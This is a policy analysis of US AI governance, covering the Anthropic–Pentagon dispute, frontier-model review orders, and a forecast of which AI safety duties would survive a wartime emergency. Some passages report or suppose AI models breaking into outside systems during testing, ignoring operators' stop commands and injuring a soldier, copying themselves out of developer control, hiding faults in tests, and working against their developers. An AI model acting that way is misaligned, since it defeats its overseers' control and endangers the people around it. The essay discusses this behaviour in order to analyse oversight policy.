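The Pentagon could ask for the existing model without the contractual limits. Government lawyers would say that this was the same product on different terms, and that the Act lets the president allocate services "upon such conditions" as he considers necessary. Anthropic could reply that the limits were part of what it sold, so Claude without them was a product it did not offer. The regulations let a company reject a priority order from a buyer who will not meet its regular terms of sale, unless the Commerce Department directs otherwise. Rozenshtein thinks neither side was certain to win, but the breadth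 of the allocation power slightly favoured the government.

The Pentagon could also demand that Anthropic retrain Claude to remove restraints built into the model. A retrained model looks much more like a new product, and the Act does not clearly let officials force a company to make one. The government's best argument from the text is that the Act defines "services" to include developing critical technology. But in 2016 a federal magistrate in New York refused to make Apple help investigators get into a locked iPhone, though under an older and weaker law. Forced retraining might also violate the First Amendment if choices about how a model behaves count as the company's speech, which courts have not settled.

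No court had to answer these questions, because Hegseth did not carry out the threat. The threat could still have worked without an order. The Act carries criminal penalties, so a company that received an order would probably have to comply under protest while asking a judge for urgent relief, and many companies would rather negotiate.

#### The supply-chain designations

Anthropic refused the terms. On 27 February Trump told federal agencies to stop using its products, and Hegseth announced that he would designate the company a supply-chain risk. Congress wrote the powers behind such designations mainly to keep out suppliers that an adversary might use to sabotage or spy on government systems. Rozenshtein had already pointed out that such a designation contradicted the earlier threat, since Hegseth was calling Anthropic both a danger to the supply chain and so essential that the government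 might compel it to sell.

The Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply chain risk under two laws, and the company had to challenge the designations in different courts. In August a federal court in California found that one was unconstitutional retaliation for the company's speech. On 25 September a federal appeals court upheld the other by two votes to one. The law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), says the majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was itself a security risk. On 13 October, according to The Next Web, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. The ruling still stood in mid-November.

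The two rulings conflict in practice more than in law, because the courts applied different statutes. But they also reflect different ways of assessing a security claim. A judge can easily agree with officials if the question is whether the risk could exist, but examining why they acted may show that they were punishing a critic. Nearly every AI company can change its models after selling access to them, so the appeals court's reasoning could cover many suppliers that have done nothing hostile.

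It is uncertain how much of this dispute came from rivalry with China. The contract clause came from a strategy that Hegseth justified by saying the country was in a race. But he introduced the clause in a passage attacking "utopian idealism" and diversity policy, and people would argue about who controls the armed forces even if there were no rival.

### The review before release

In spring 2026 a different security argument pushed the administration towards more oversight. Anthropic had announced Mythos, a model it considered too dangerous to release to the public, and the concern was that such models could find and exploit weaknesses in computer systems. *Trump’s new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration’s stance* (Cameron, 2026) reports that Mythos helped inspire a draft order on AI safety.

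Trump planned to sign the draft order on 21 May but withdrew it. Crowell & Moring's *Executive Order Creates Voluntary Regulatory Regime of Frontier AI Models* (2026) attributes this to concern that the order would "get in the way of" American competitiveness. Trump had reportedly heard from David Sacks, his former AI adviser, and from technology executives (Mitchell, *Trump Signs Scaled-Back Executive Order on Preventing AI Cyber Threats*, 2026). One version had allowed a 90-day review, according to Particle.news' *Trump Orders Voluntary 30-Day Government Access to Frontier AI Models* (2026).

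The order he signed on 2 June, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, asks for up to 30 days. The process has three steps:

1. Agencies develop a classified test of how well models can carry out cyberattacks. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which belongs to the Defense Department, decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models".
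2. The developer of a covered model may give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners.
3. The developer and the government together choose the partners who get early access, such as operators of critical infrastructure.

Agencies had until 1 August to design the voluntary framework (Rubin, Gass and colleagues, 2026, *President Trump Signs Executive Order Establishing AI Cybersecurity and Frontier Model Framework*). The order binds those agencies but gives them no power over a developer that declines to take part. This part of the order also cannot be used to create "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". A company could therefore release a model that did very badly in the review.

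Companies still have reasons to take part. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026), in *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security, Early Government Access*, warn that a developer that stays out may be at a disadvantage in winning government contracts or getting access to federal cybersecurity resources. They also think the framework could become a foundation for stronger oversight. The framework goes further than Biden's 2023 reporting duty in that officials can examine the model instead of relying on the company's account of its own tests. But Biden's duty was compulsory and not limited to cyberattacks.

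Choosing the NSA has advantages, since few civilian agencies know as much about hacking. But the NSA also uses hacking tools, and its parent department wants new models quickly. The test and the threshold may both remain classified, which would prevent outsiders from checking them.

### The September order and accord

By September several developers had disclosed incidents in which their models broke into outside systems during testing. On 29 September Trump and the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes its four layers of control:

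- Internal controls should monitor a model's abilities and behaviour in training and use, including cyber, biological and chemical risks.
- A separate internal team should check that the controls work and that staff fix the problems they find.
- An independent outside auditor or evaluator should assess the controls.
- An independent committee of the company's board should oversee all of this.

The outside audit matters because only one of the three state laws, Illinois's, requires one, and not until 2028. But the accord creates no regulatory requirement or penalty. Trump called it "morally binding" and said companies should police themselves. Robles (2026), in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*, reports that Vance also stressed working with AI companies instead of regulating them.

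The signatories disagreed about what they had signed. Basu (2026) reports in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* that Amodei told reporters the accord was only "a start", while Sacks said the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety. The accord mentions that laws might eventually follow, but a state could enforce some of it sooner. If a developer wrote these controls into the safety framework that California requires it to publish, the state could fine the developer for ignoring them.

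The order that Trump signed the same day changed much less. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) presents it as replacing the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence". Federal agencies must use the new term, but the legal definition stays the same for now. Trump gave his science adviser 60 days to draft a new definition for Congress, according to *Trump orders US agencies to call AI 'super intelligence'* (Stanciuc, 2026). That draft could matter more than the name, because a narrower or wider statutory definition would change which systems other laws cover.

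### American and Chinese statements

The United States and China have also discussed limits that would apply to both. In November 2024, Biden and President Xi Jinping agreed that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. After a summit in September 2026, the United States announced a dialogue on AI and a channel for communicating about AI incidents, according to Axios.

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen in November. Trump said they agreed that some "joint guardrails" were needed but gave no details. The Chinese account called for keeping AI "always under human control", according to Catherine Thorbecke's column *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the leaders had also agreed that humans must be involved in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America found no such agreement in any written statement from the talks.

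None of these statements is a treaty, and neither government has said how it would check the other's compliance. But the statements weaken the race argument's premise that China would reject any limit. Chinese officials also have domestic reasons to want some limits. In November an essay in *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theory journal, warned that an intelligence explosion could threaten human survival. American officials can reasonably answer that publishing an essay does not slow AI research.

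### What research says about race rhetoric

In *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (2018), Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh examined the language of an AI race and distinguished three dangers. First, talk of a race can make officials too insecure to deliberate properly, even if nobody is racing, and can provoke the race it describes. Second, an actual race can lead developers to cut corners on safety. Third, a winner might gain so much power that others would have reason to fear it or attack first. They recommended presenting AI as a shared project with benefits for everyone. Their argument was conceptual, and they did not measure how often these dangers occur.

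*Racing to the Precipice* (2016), by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, models the second danger mathematically. In the model, teams can move faster by taking fewer safety precautions, and the fastest team wins. Adding teams can increase the risk of disaster. Giving teams more information about each other's abilities can also increase it, because a team that knows it is slightly behind has a strong reason to take more risk. The model assumes that speed and safety conflict, which is not always true, and that one team wins outright.

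In *The Most Dangerous Fiction* (2025), Ó hÉigeartaigh argued that there was little evidence for American companies' and officials' claims that China was racing, as a nation, towards superintelligence. Even if he was right then, the two countries were competing in commercial and military AI, and Chinese models have since stayed within months of the best American ones. Officials can therefore worry about falling behind without believing in a race to superintelligence.

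Evidence on whether the rhetoric persuades the public is limited. In *Artificial Intelligence: American Attitudes and Trends* (2019), Baobao Zhang and Allan Dafoe randomly gave American adults different messages about competition with China. The nationalist message had little effect, but a warning about the dangers of an arms race reduced support for investing more in military AI. They asked about military spending and cooperation but did not test support for domestic safety rules.

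A 2025 survey by Gallup and the Special Competitive Studies Project, *Reward, Risk, and Regulation*, comes closer to that question. Eighty percent of Americans surveyed preferred to keep safety rules even if AI development slowed, while 9 percent preferred to develop AI as fast as possible. But the survey did not test whether a message about the race with China would change people's minds. Someone who supports safety rules in general might still give up a particular one after hearing that China was about to take the lead.

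### Which rules have weakened and which have appeared

The measures since 2025 differ greatly in what they oblige anyone to do:

| Measure | Who must obey it | What it does not do |
|---|---|---|
| AI Action Plan, July 2025 | Nobody, until agencies act on it | Change any law |
| Order on state AI laws, December 2025 | Federal agencies | Cancel a state law |
| Pentagon AI strategy, January 2026 | Defense Department staff, and suppliers through their contracts | Override a statute |
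| Order on frontier models, June 2026 | Federal agencies | Require a developer to take part |
| "Super intelligence" order, September 2026 | Federal agencies, in their wording | Change the legal definition |
| Industry accord, September 2026 | Nobody, in law | Create a penalty |
| US–China statements, November 2026 | Nobody, in law | Provide a way to check compliance |

The race argument has mostly weakened rules that rested on executive decisions, including the Pentagon's internal tests and the limits that suppliers placed on military use. When its supporters needed votes for the proposed moratorium on state AI laws, the Senate rejected it almost unanimously. This fits securitisation theory fairly well, because senators were an audience that could refuse the claim, while Hegseth could change his department's requirements without anyone's agreement.

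The race has also led to binding rules, but mainly ones that restrict rivals. In October 2022 the Commerce Department limited exports of advanced AI chips to China, and a company that breaks such controls can face criminal charges. In December 2025, however, Trump agreed to let Nvidia sell a more powerful chip to approved Chinese customers. Supporters say such sales help the United States compete by keeping China dependent on American technology, while opponents say they help China catch up.

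The new federal safety measures for frontier developers are voluntary. Officials created the June review because they feared that a model might be dangerous whoever built it, rather than because of the race with China. Worry about competitiveness then delayed the order and probably helped to weaken it.

Rivalry with China cannot explain all of this. Trump also opposed much regulation outside AI, and developers had commercial reasons to resist rules whatever China did. Many of these rules might have weakened without a race, though officials would have needed another argument for treating a delay for testing as a military danger.

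## Which AI safety obligations would survive a security emergency?

No country has gone through a war with AI safety laws in force, so any answer to this question is a forecast. This one is inferred from the historical cases, and its scores are judgements. It assumes a military crisis between the United States and China in which the president says AI rules are holding the country back. It also assumes that today's state laws and the main proposals in Congress are in force when the crisis begins. An obligation survives if, a year later, it still binds frontier developers and someone still enforces it.

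### Scoring the obligations

Five questions about a rule seem to explain much of what happened in the earlier cases:

- Does it delay the activity that officials want to speed up? Antitrust trials took managers away from war production, so officials postponed them.
- Does the security agency benefit from it? British officials restored limits on hours partly because tired workers produced less.
- Who enforces it? State officials and private plaintiffs have less reason to accept a president's security claim than officials he can dismiss.
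- Who is visibly harmed without it? Construction workers and their unions got their wage rule back eight weeks after Hurricane Katrina.
- Can someone waive it unseen? Nobody can object to an exemption they don't know about.

In the table, 1 means that the answer favours survival, 0 means that it doesn't, and ½ means that it is mixed.

| Obligation | Little delay | Agency benefits | Enforcer outside the federal executive | Visible victims | Hard to waive unseen | Total |
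|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Protection of model weights | ½ | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 3½ |
| Whistleblower protection | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | ½ | 3½ |
| Confidential incident reports | 1 | ½ | 1 | ½ | 0 | 3 |
| Liability | ½ | 0 | 1 | 1 | ½ | 3 |
| Published safety frameworks | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | ½ | 2½ |
| Independent audits | ½ | ½ | ½ | 0 | ½ | 2 |
| Government testing | ½ | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1½ |
| Approval before release | 0 | ½ | 0 | 0 | ½ | 1 |
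| Limits on capability | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The totals give each question equal weight, which is probably wrong. A security agency's own interest in a rule seems to have mattered more than most other factors, so government testing is higher in the forecast than it would be by score alone. Whistleblower protection is lower than it would be by score, because an employee on a secret project may be unable to show a court the evidence.

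In the forecast, high confidence means a chance of at least 80 percent, medium means 65 to 80 percent, and low means only somewhat better than even.

| Obligation | Forecast after a year | Closest precedent | Likely route of erosion | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Protection of model weights | Survives, probably with stricter rules | SUBSAFE submarine certification | Companies certify themselves | High |
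| Government testing | Survives mainly for cyber and weapons risks | The Pentagon's weapons-testing office | Shorter tests and secret results | Medium |
| Confidential incident reports | Survive for civilian uses, fail for classified ones | The securities record-keeping clause | Classification and contract terms | Medium |
| Liability | Survives for civilian products | Indemnification of defence contractors | Government indemnities and secrecy claims | Medium |
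| Published safety frameworks | Survive with more gaps | Patent secrecy orders | Redaction | Medium |
| Whistleblower protection | Survives in civilian work, fails in much secret work | Union rights at the patent office | Broad readings of "national security" | Low |
| Independent audits | Postponed or narrowed | Outside cyber security checks on Pentagon contractors | A later start date | Medium |
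| Approval before release | Waived for models the government wants | Senior reviews of autonomous weapons | "Urgent need" waivers | High |
| Limits on capability | Suspended, unless China accepts similar limits | The eight-hour limit on federal work | Suspension by Congress or the president | High |

### Why some rank higher

Model weights are the numbers that make up a trained model, and anyone who copies them has the model. A government worried about China therefore has a strong reason to make developers guard them. New York already requires large developers to explain in their frameworks how they secure unreleased weights, according to the act's text from the New York State Senate. Officials are more likely to relax the checks on developers than the duty itself, as the Pentagon did with its contractors' cyber security. Rules against foreign theft may do little to stop a model from copying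 itself out of its developer's control.

Government testing would probably survive where the results are useful to the military. Officials want to know whether a model can break into computer networks, to defend their own and to attack others. They have less immediate use for a slow study of whether the model deceives its developer. The Pentagon's weapons-testing office still exists but oversees only a small share of fast-track programmes.

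Independent audit requirements are more vulnerable because only Illinois has one. Legislators can also drop them without an emergency. MultiState notes that New York's legislators did so while keeping the 72-hour incident report. In a crisis, developers could also argue that auditors might leak secrets.

Liability would be harder to remove openly, since injured people would object and courts would hear them. The government can instead indemnify the company, as it already does for some defence contractors. It can also end some cases by invoking the state secrets privilege. Law360's *Gov't Defeats IP Case By Invoking State Secrets Privilege* reports that the government defeated a patent and copyright suit over object-identification software this way. Although that was a property dispute, someone injured by a secret AI system could face the same obstacle.

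The threat to whistleblowers resembles a recent dispute over union rights. Federal law lets a president end collective bargaining at agencies whose primary function is intelligence, investigation or national security. In 2025 Trump applied it to the part of the patent office that examines applications, whose main link to national security is reviewing inventions for secrecy. IPWatchdog's *Patent Examiners' Union Moves to Enjoin Trump from Barring Membership* (2025) quotes a former patent commissioner who said these reviews involve "only a few dozen" of about 10,000 employees. The unions sued, alleging among other things that Trump was retaliating against them for their speech. The law doesn't cover AI companies, so the case shows only how far officials can go in using a small security function to justify an exemption. California's exemption for conflicting federal contracts threatens whistleblowers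 at those companies more directly.

Approval before release is the procedural duty least likely to survive a security emergency because its purpose is to make a developer wait. The deputy defense secretary can already waive the senior review of an autonomous weapon, and a commerce secretary could come under pressure to do the same for a new model. In May 2026, worry about competitiveness helped delay even a voluntary review.

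A limit on AI capability would face the same pressure and have fewer defenders. In wartime, Congress replaced the absolute eight-hour limit on federal work with overtime pay. Officials might similarly replace a ban on training more capable models with extra security requirements. A limit that also bound China would be different because suspending it would free China too, but neither the United States nor China has agreed to one.

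### The securities record-keeping clause

Two older exemptions suggest what could happen to AI disclosure rules. One comes from the 1977 law that banned foreign bribery, which also requires public companies to keep accurate books and maintain internal controls so that managers can account for the company's money. A company secretly helping an intelligence agency might have trouble complying. If it built a listening post for the agency and recorded the cost honestly, its accountants would learn about the project.

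Congress therefore added section 13(b)(3) to the Securities Exchange Act. Under the text in OpenJurist's *15 USC 78m*, it works as follows:

1. The president authorises the head of an agency responsible for national security to issue directives.
2. The agency head gives the company a "specific, written directive" that sets out the facts and circumstances.
3. Anyone who cooperates under the directive has no duty or liability under the record-keeping rules for what it covers.
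4. The directive expires after a year unless the agency head renews it in writing.
5. The agency keeps a file of its directives, and each October it sends a summary to the House and Senate intelligence committees.

The clause doesn't require anyone to tell shareholders, the company's auditor or the Securities and Exchange Commission.

An earlier draft, the SEC Historical Society's *Proposed Amendatory Language (S. 305)* (1977), would have excused a company only as far as following the rules was likely to disclose classified information. The final text is broader and covers "matters concerning the national security", whether or not the information is classified. Under the draft, the president would also have received copies of all the directives each year and certified that they involved classified matters and complied with the law. The final text instead requires presidential authority in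 advance and sends the summaries to Congress. According to a note accompanying the draft, the exemption should not stop the Commission from investigating misuse.

In May 2006 President George W. Bush delegated his part of the process to the director of national intelligence, John Negroponte, in a memorandum titled *Assignment of Function Relating to Granting of Authority* (Federal Register, 2006). *Intelligence Czar Can Waive SEC Rules* (Kopecki, 2006) reported that officials believed no president had delegated the power outside the Oval Office before. The White House refused to say whether any president had ever used it, and the securities lawyers consulted for the article had not heard of it. William McLucas, a former SEC enforcement chief, feared that secrecy could tempt companies "to play fast and loose with their numbers".

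The clause excuses a company only from the duties to keep books and controls, although Kopecki's article describes the power as also covering disclosure to investors. The company must still file its public reports. According to the 1977 draft, the Commission's rules already made narrow exceptions for classified information in those reports. But investors have little way of knowing whether a report is based on incomplete books.

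Ordinary companies have had to keep accurate books for nearly fifty years despite this exemption. The exemption probably causes little harm if agencies use it rarely, but the public can't tell how often they do. It still has better safeguards than California's AI law, which requires no directive, expiry date or report to legislators when a federal contract overrides a safety duty.

### Secrecy orders on patents

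Patent secrecy is a better-documented precedent because the patent office publishes totals. An inventor normally gets exclusive rights in return for publishing how the invention works, but under the Invention Secrecy Act of 1951, the government can stop the publication and withhold the patent.

Patent office staff screen each application and send those that might affect security to a defence agency. If the agency's head decides that disclosure would harm national security, the commissioner for patents "must issue a secrecy order", according to the Federal Register (2025). The rules also cover provisional applications (USPTO, *120 Secrecy Orders*). An inventor who knowingly discloses the invention without permission faces a fine of up to $10,000, two years in prison, or both, and may lose the claim to a patent.

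An order lasts up to a year, but the commissioner must renew it whenever the agency determines that the national interest still requires secrecy. The text published by Justia also extends an order automatically through a war and the year after it, or through a declared national emergency and the six months after it. President Truman's 1950 emergency kept orders in force for almost three decades, so the yearly review had little effect until the late 1970s.

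The figures below come from the Federation of American Scientists' *Invention Secrecy Activity*, which reproduces patent office data through fiscal year 2024, and from two less authoritative sources for 2025.

| Fiscal year | New orders | Of these, on private inventors | Orders lifted | In force at year's end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 45 | 21 | 8 | 5,915 |
| 2021 | 61 | 29 | 0 | 5,976 |
| 2022 | 87 | 1 | 6 | 6,057 |
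| 2023 | 125 | 25 | 27 | 6,155 |
| 2024 | 356 | 0 | 40 | 6,471 |
| 2025 | 102 | 18 | 30 | 6,543 |

*National Security and the Suppression of Invention* (2024), a web article updated since its first publication, gives the latest total of 6,543 orders. *Your patent sucks*, a transcribed discussion, gives the same total and reports 18 orders on private inventors. The total is consistent with the official 2024 figure of 6,471, plus 102 new orders and minus 30 lifted ones. The Navy and the Air Force requested 281 of the 356 new orders in 2024.

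Secrecy orders on this small group of inventions tended to accumulate. Over the six years, officials imposed 776 orders and lifted 111. They had lifted more than 6,500 after the Second World War, but by 1951 nearly 2,400 were in force again. The publication rule survived for everyone else. The patent office receives about 600,000 applications a year, so even the 356 orders of 2024 affected fewer than one in a thousand, and most of them concerned inventions in which the government already had an interest.

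People under these orders have had little success in court. By 2013, nobody seemed to have challenged an order on a private inventor as a violation of free speech (Federation of American Scientists, 2013). Inventors can ask for compensation, but if they don't reach a settlement with the agency, it may pay up to 75 percent of what it considers fair and leave them to sue for the rest. An inventor who can't show an invention to buyers will find it hard to prove that anyone would have bought it. In 1980, a court allowed a claim by an inventor named Constant to proceed, but he lost after trial because his evidence of damages was speculative (Sierra IP Law, *Invention Secrecy Act of 1951*). An order may also be lifted too late to help the inventor. The Federation of American Scientists found that the patent office had no record of a patent on any invention released from secrecy in 2018.

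Developers would probably keep publishing their AI safety frameworks, but details about cyberattacks, biological weapons and military customers would disappear, perhaps for good. The AI laws make such cuts easier than the patent law does, because a developer can redact a document without an agency order. Inventors also have a reason to resist secrecy because they usually want to publish, whereas a developer may be glad to leave out an embarrassing test result. Developers must still describe each cut as far as secrecy allows, which helps readers.

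Congress could go further by passing an AI law like the Atomic Energy Act, which treats some information about nuclear weapons as secret from the moment anyone creates it, even if that person used only public sources. Such a law could restrict safety research by people who have never worked for the government. In 1979 a judge relied on the Act to temporarily stop *The Progressive* magazine from publishing an article about the hydrogen bomb. The government dropped the case after similar material appeared elsewhere.

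### A 72-hour report from a classified deployment

Under New York's RAISE Act, in force from January 2027, incident reporting could fail even if no one grants an exemption. Suppose a large frontier developer supplies a model that steers cargo vehicles at a secret military depot. At 9 a.m. on Monday 1 February 2027, one of the developer's engineers learns that the model kept a vehicle moving after operators told it to stop. The vehicle broke a soldier's leg.

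The company first has to decide whether the act applies. The act covers frontier models developed, deployed or operated at least partly in New York, with no exception for federal contractors. If the depot uses the same model that the company sells to New York banks, the act probably applies. It might not apply to a separate military version built and run entirely in other states.

The injury probably counts as a "critical safety incident" even though the depot's work is lawful federal activity, because the term includes any loss of control that causes death or bodily injury. But the act doesn't define "loss of control", so the company could still argue that the vehicle simply malfunctioned.

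The company must report within 72 hours of learning enough to reasonably believe that an incident occurred, so its report is due by 9 a.m. on Thursday. Legislators won that wording late in the process. Route Fifty's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs* (2025) reports that the governor had proposed a 15-day deadline, as in California, and would have required a report only once an incident had definitely happened. Under her version, the company could have waited for a military inquiry to finish before reporting.

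If the same fault puts people at other depots in imminent danger, the company has only until Tuesday morning to tell an appropriate authority. It can tell a federal authority, so this warning need not reveal secrets to the state.

The Thursday report is harder because the company can't redact it like a published document. It must give the date, the reason the incident qualifies, a short description, and whether the incident involved the company's internal use of the model. New York keeps incident reports out of public records, but that doesn't authorize state staff to read classified information.

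The company's best option is to ask the military on Monday to approve an unclassified statement that a person was injured on 1 February after operators lost control of a model, and that this was not internal use. That would probably satisfy the act. But the military has no duty to answer by Thursday, and it might consider even the injury secret, just as the Air Force refused to confirm whether Groom Lake had hazardous waste. The company would then have to choose between risking a crime under federal secrecy law and risking a state fine of up to $1 million. It would almost certainly stay silent and, if the state sued, argue that federal law overrides the state's.

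Reporting to a federal agency instead wouldn't solve the problem. New York can accept a federal reporting rule in place of its own if the federal rule is at least as strict, but the developer must send the state a copy of each report when it files with the agency.

The state would also have to find out that a developer had failed to report an incident. Members of the public can report incidents, as Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California Law* explains, but a soldier who did so might break secrecy rules, and the act doesn't let private individuals sue. If the military runs the model on its own network, the developer may never learn of the injury either, in which case the 72-hour reporting period would never start and nobody would have broken the act.

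New York could make this less likely by creating a short form for classified incidents that asks only for the date and type. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) notes that the state's frontier AI act gives broad rulemaking power to its financial regulator, which has regulated cybersecurity for almost a decade. But the firm warns that the act could conflict with federal efforts to limit state AI laws. A short form would not help if the military kept the incident from the developer.

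### Objections to reasoning from precedent

The sample is small, mostly American, and full of cases that historians remember because something went wrong. The five questions come from those cases, which partly explains why they fit the past well. They predict timing poorly. For example, they could not have predicted when a president would first use the Clean Air Act's exemption for toxic pollutants, because none of them concerns who holds office. A better test would be to score rules before an emergency and check the results afterwards, as someone could now do with this forecast.

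Private ownership makes the comparison with weapons plants and submarines less reliable. AI companies can lobby for exemptions, as meatpackers did in 2020, but they can also refuse a government's terms, as Anthropic did. Many of their customers are hospitals, banks and foreign firms that would still want safe products during a crisis, which is a good reason to expect civilian safeguards to last longer than military ones. This reason would be weaker if the government took over the leading projects.

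Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, predicted in *Situational Awareness* (2024) that some form of government AI project would exist by 2027 or 2028. He agrees that security for model weights would become much stricter, but argues that a country with a comfortable lead could slow down for safety. Naval Reactors is a more encouraging precedent for this than the nuclear weapons plants, whose safety the United States neglected even in periods when it was well ahead of the Soviet Union.

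*AI 2027* (2025), a scenario by Daniel Kokotajlo and four colleagues, gives more weight to whistleblowers. In it, China steals an American model, and the government responds by tightening security. The public learns that a later model is working against its developer only because someone leaks a memo. A story with two possible endings can't confirm a ranking, but it is a good reason not to treat whistleblower protection as unimportant just because it might not survive.

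Some legal scholars think secret work needs its own rules instead of exemptions from the ordinary ones. Law professor Ashley Deeks suggested in *Regulating National Security AI Like Covert Action?* (2023) that Congress borrow from the law on covert operations, which requires the president to approve an operation in writing and inform the intelligence committees. Her proposal resembles the securities clause and would give someone outside the executive branch a record of high-risk systems. Oversight would still depend on a few members of Congress who can't discuss what they read.

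A more basic objection is that AI safety and national security may conflict less than the forecast assumes. A model that ignores its operators endangers the army using it. If the emergency began with an American model attacking American networks, officials might demand testing and approval before release, and the forecast for both requirements would probably reverse. Similar fears about Anthropic's Mythos model helped produce the voluntary review of June 2026. But the military benefits only from rules against failures it can see and doesn't want. It may welcome a dangerous hacking ability, and a model that hides its faults in tests could seem reliable until it is widely used. British officials could see from weekly output figures that long hours were a mistake, but nobody has an equally simple measure of whether a model can be trusted.

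The forecast's one-year test is also too generous for some harms. Officials could restore labour laws or recover excessive profits after a war. But if a developer releases the weights of a dangerous model, nobody can reliably recall the copies, even if officials restore the approval rule a month later. Approval before release and limits on capability are the obligations meant to prevent that kind of harm, but the record gives less reason to rely on them than on any of the others.
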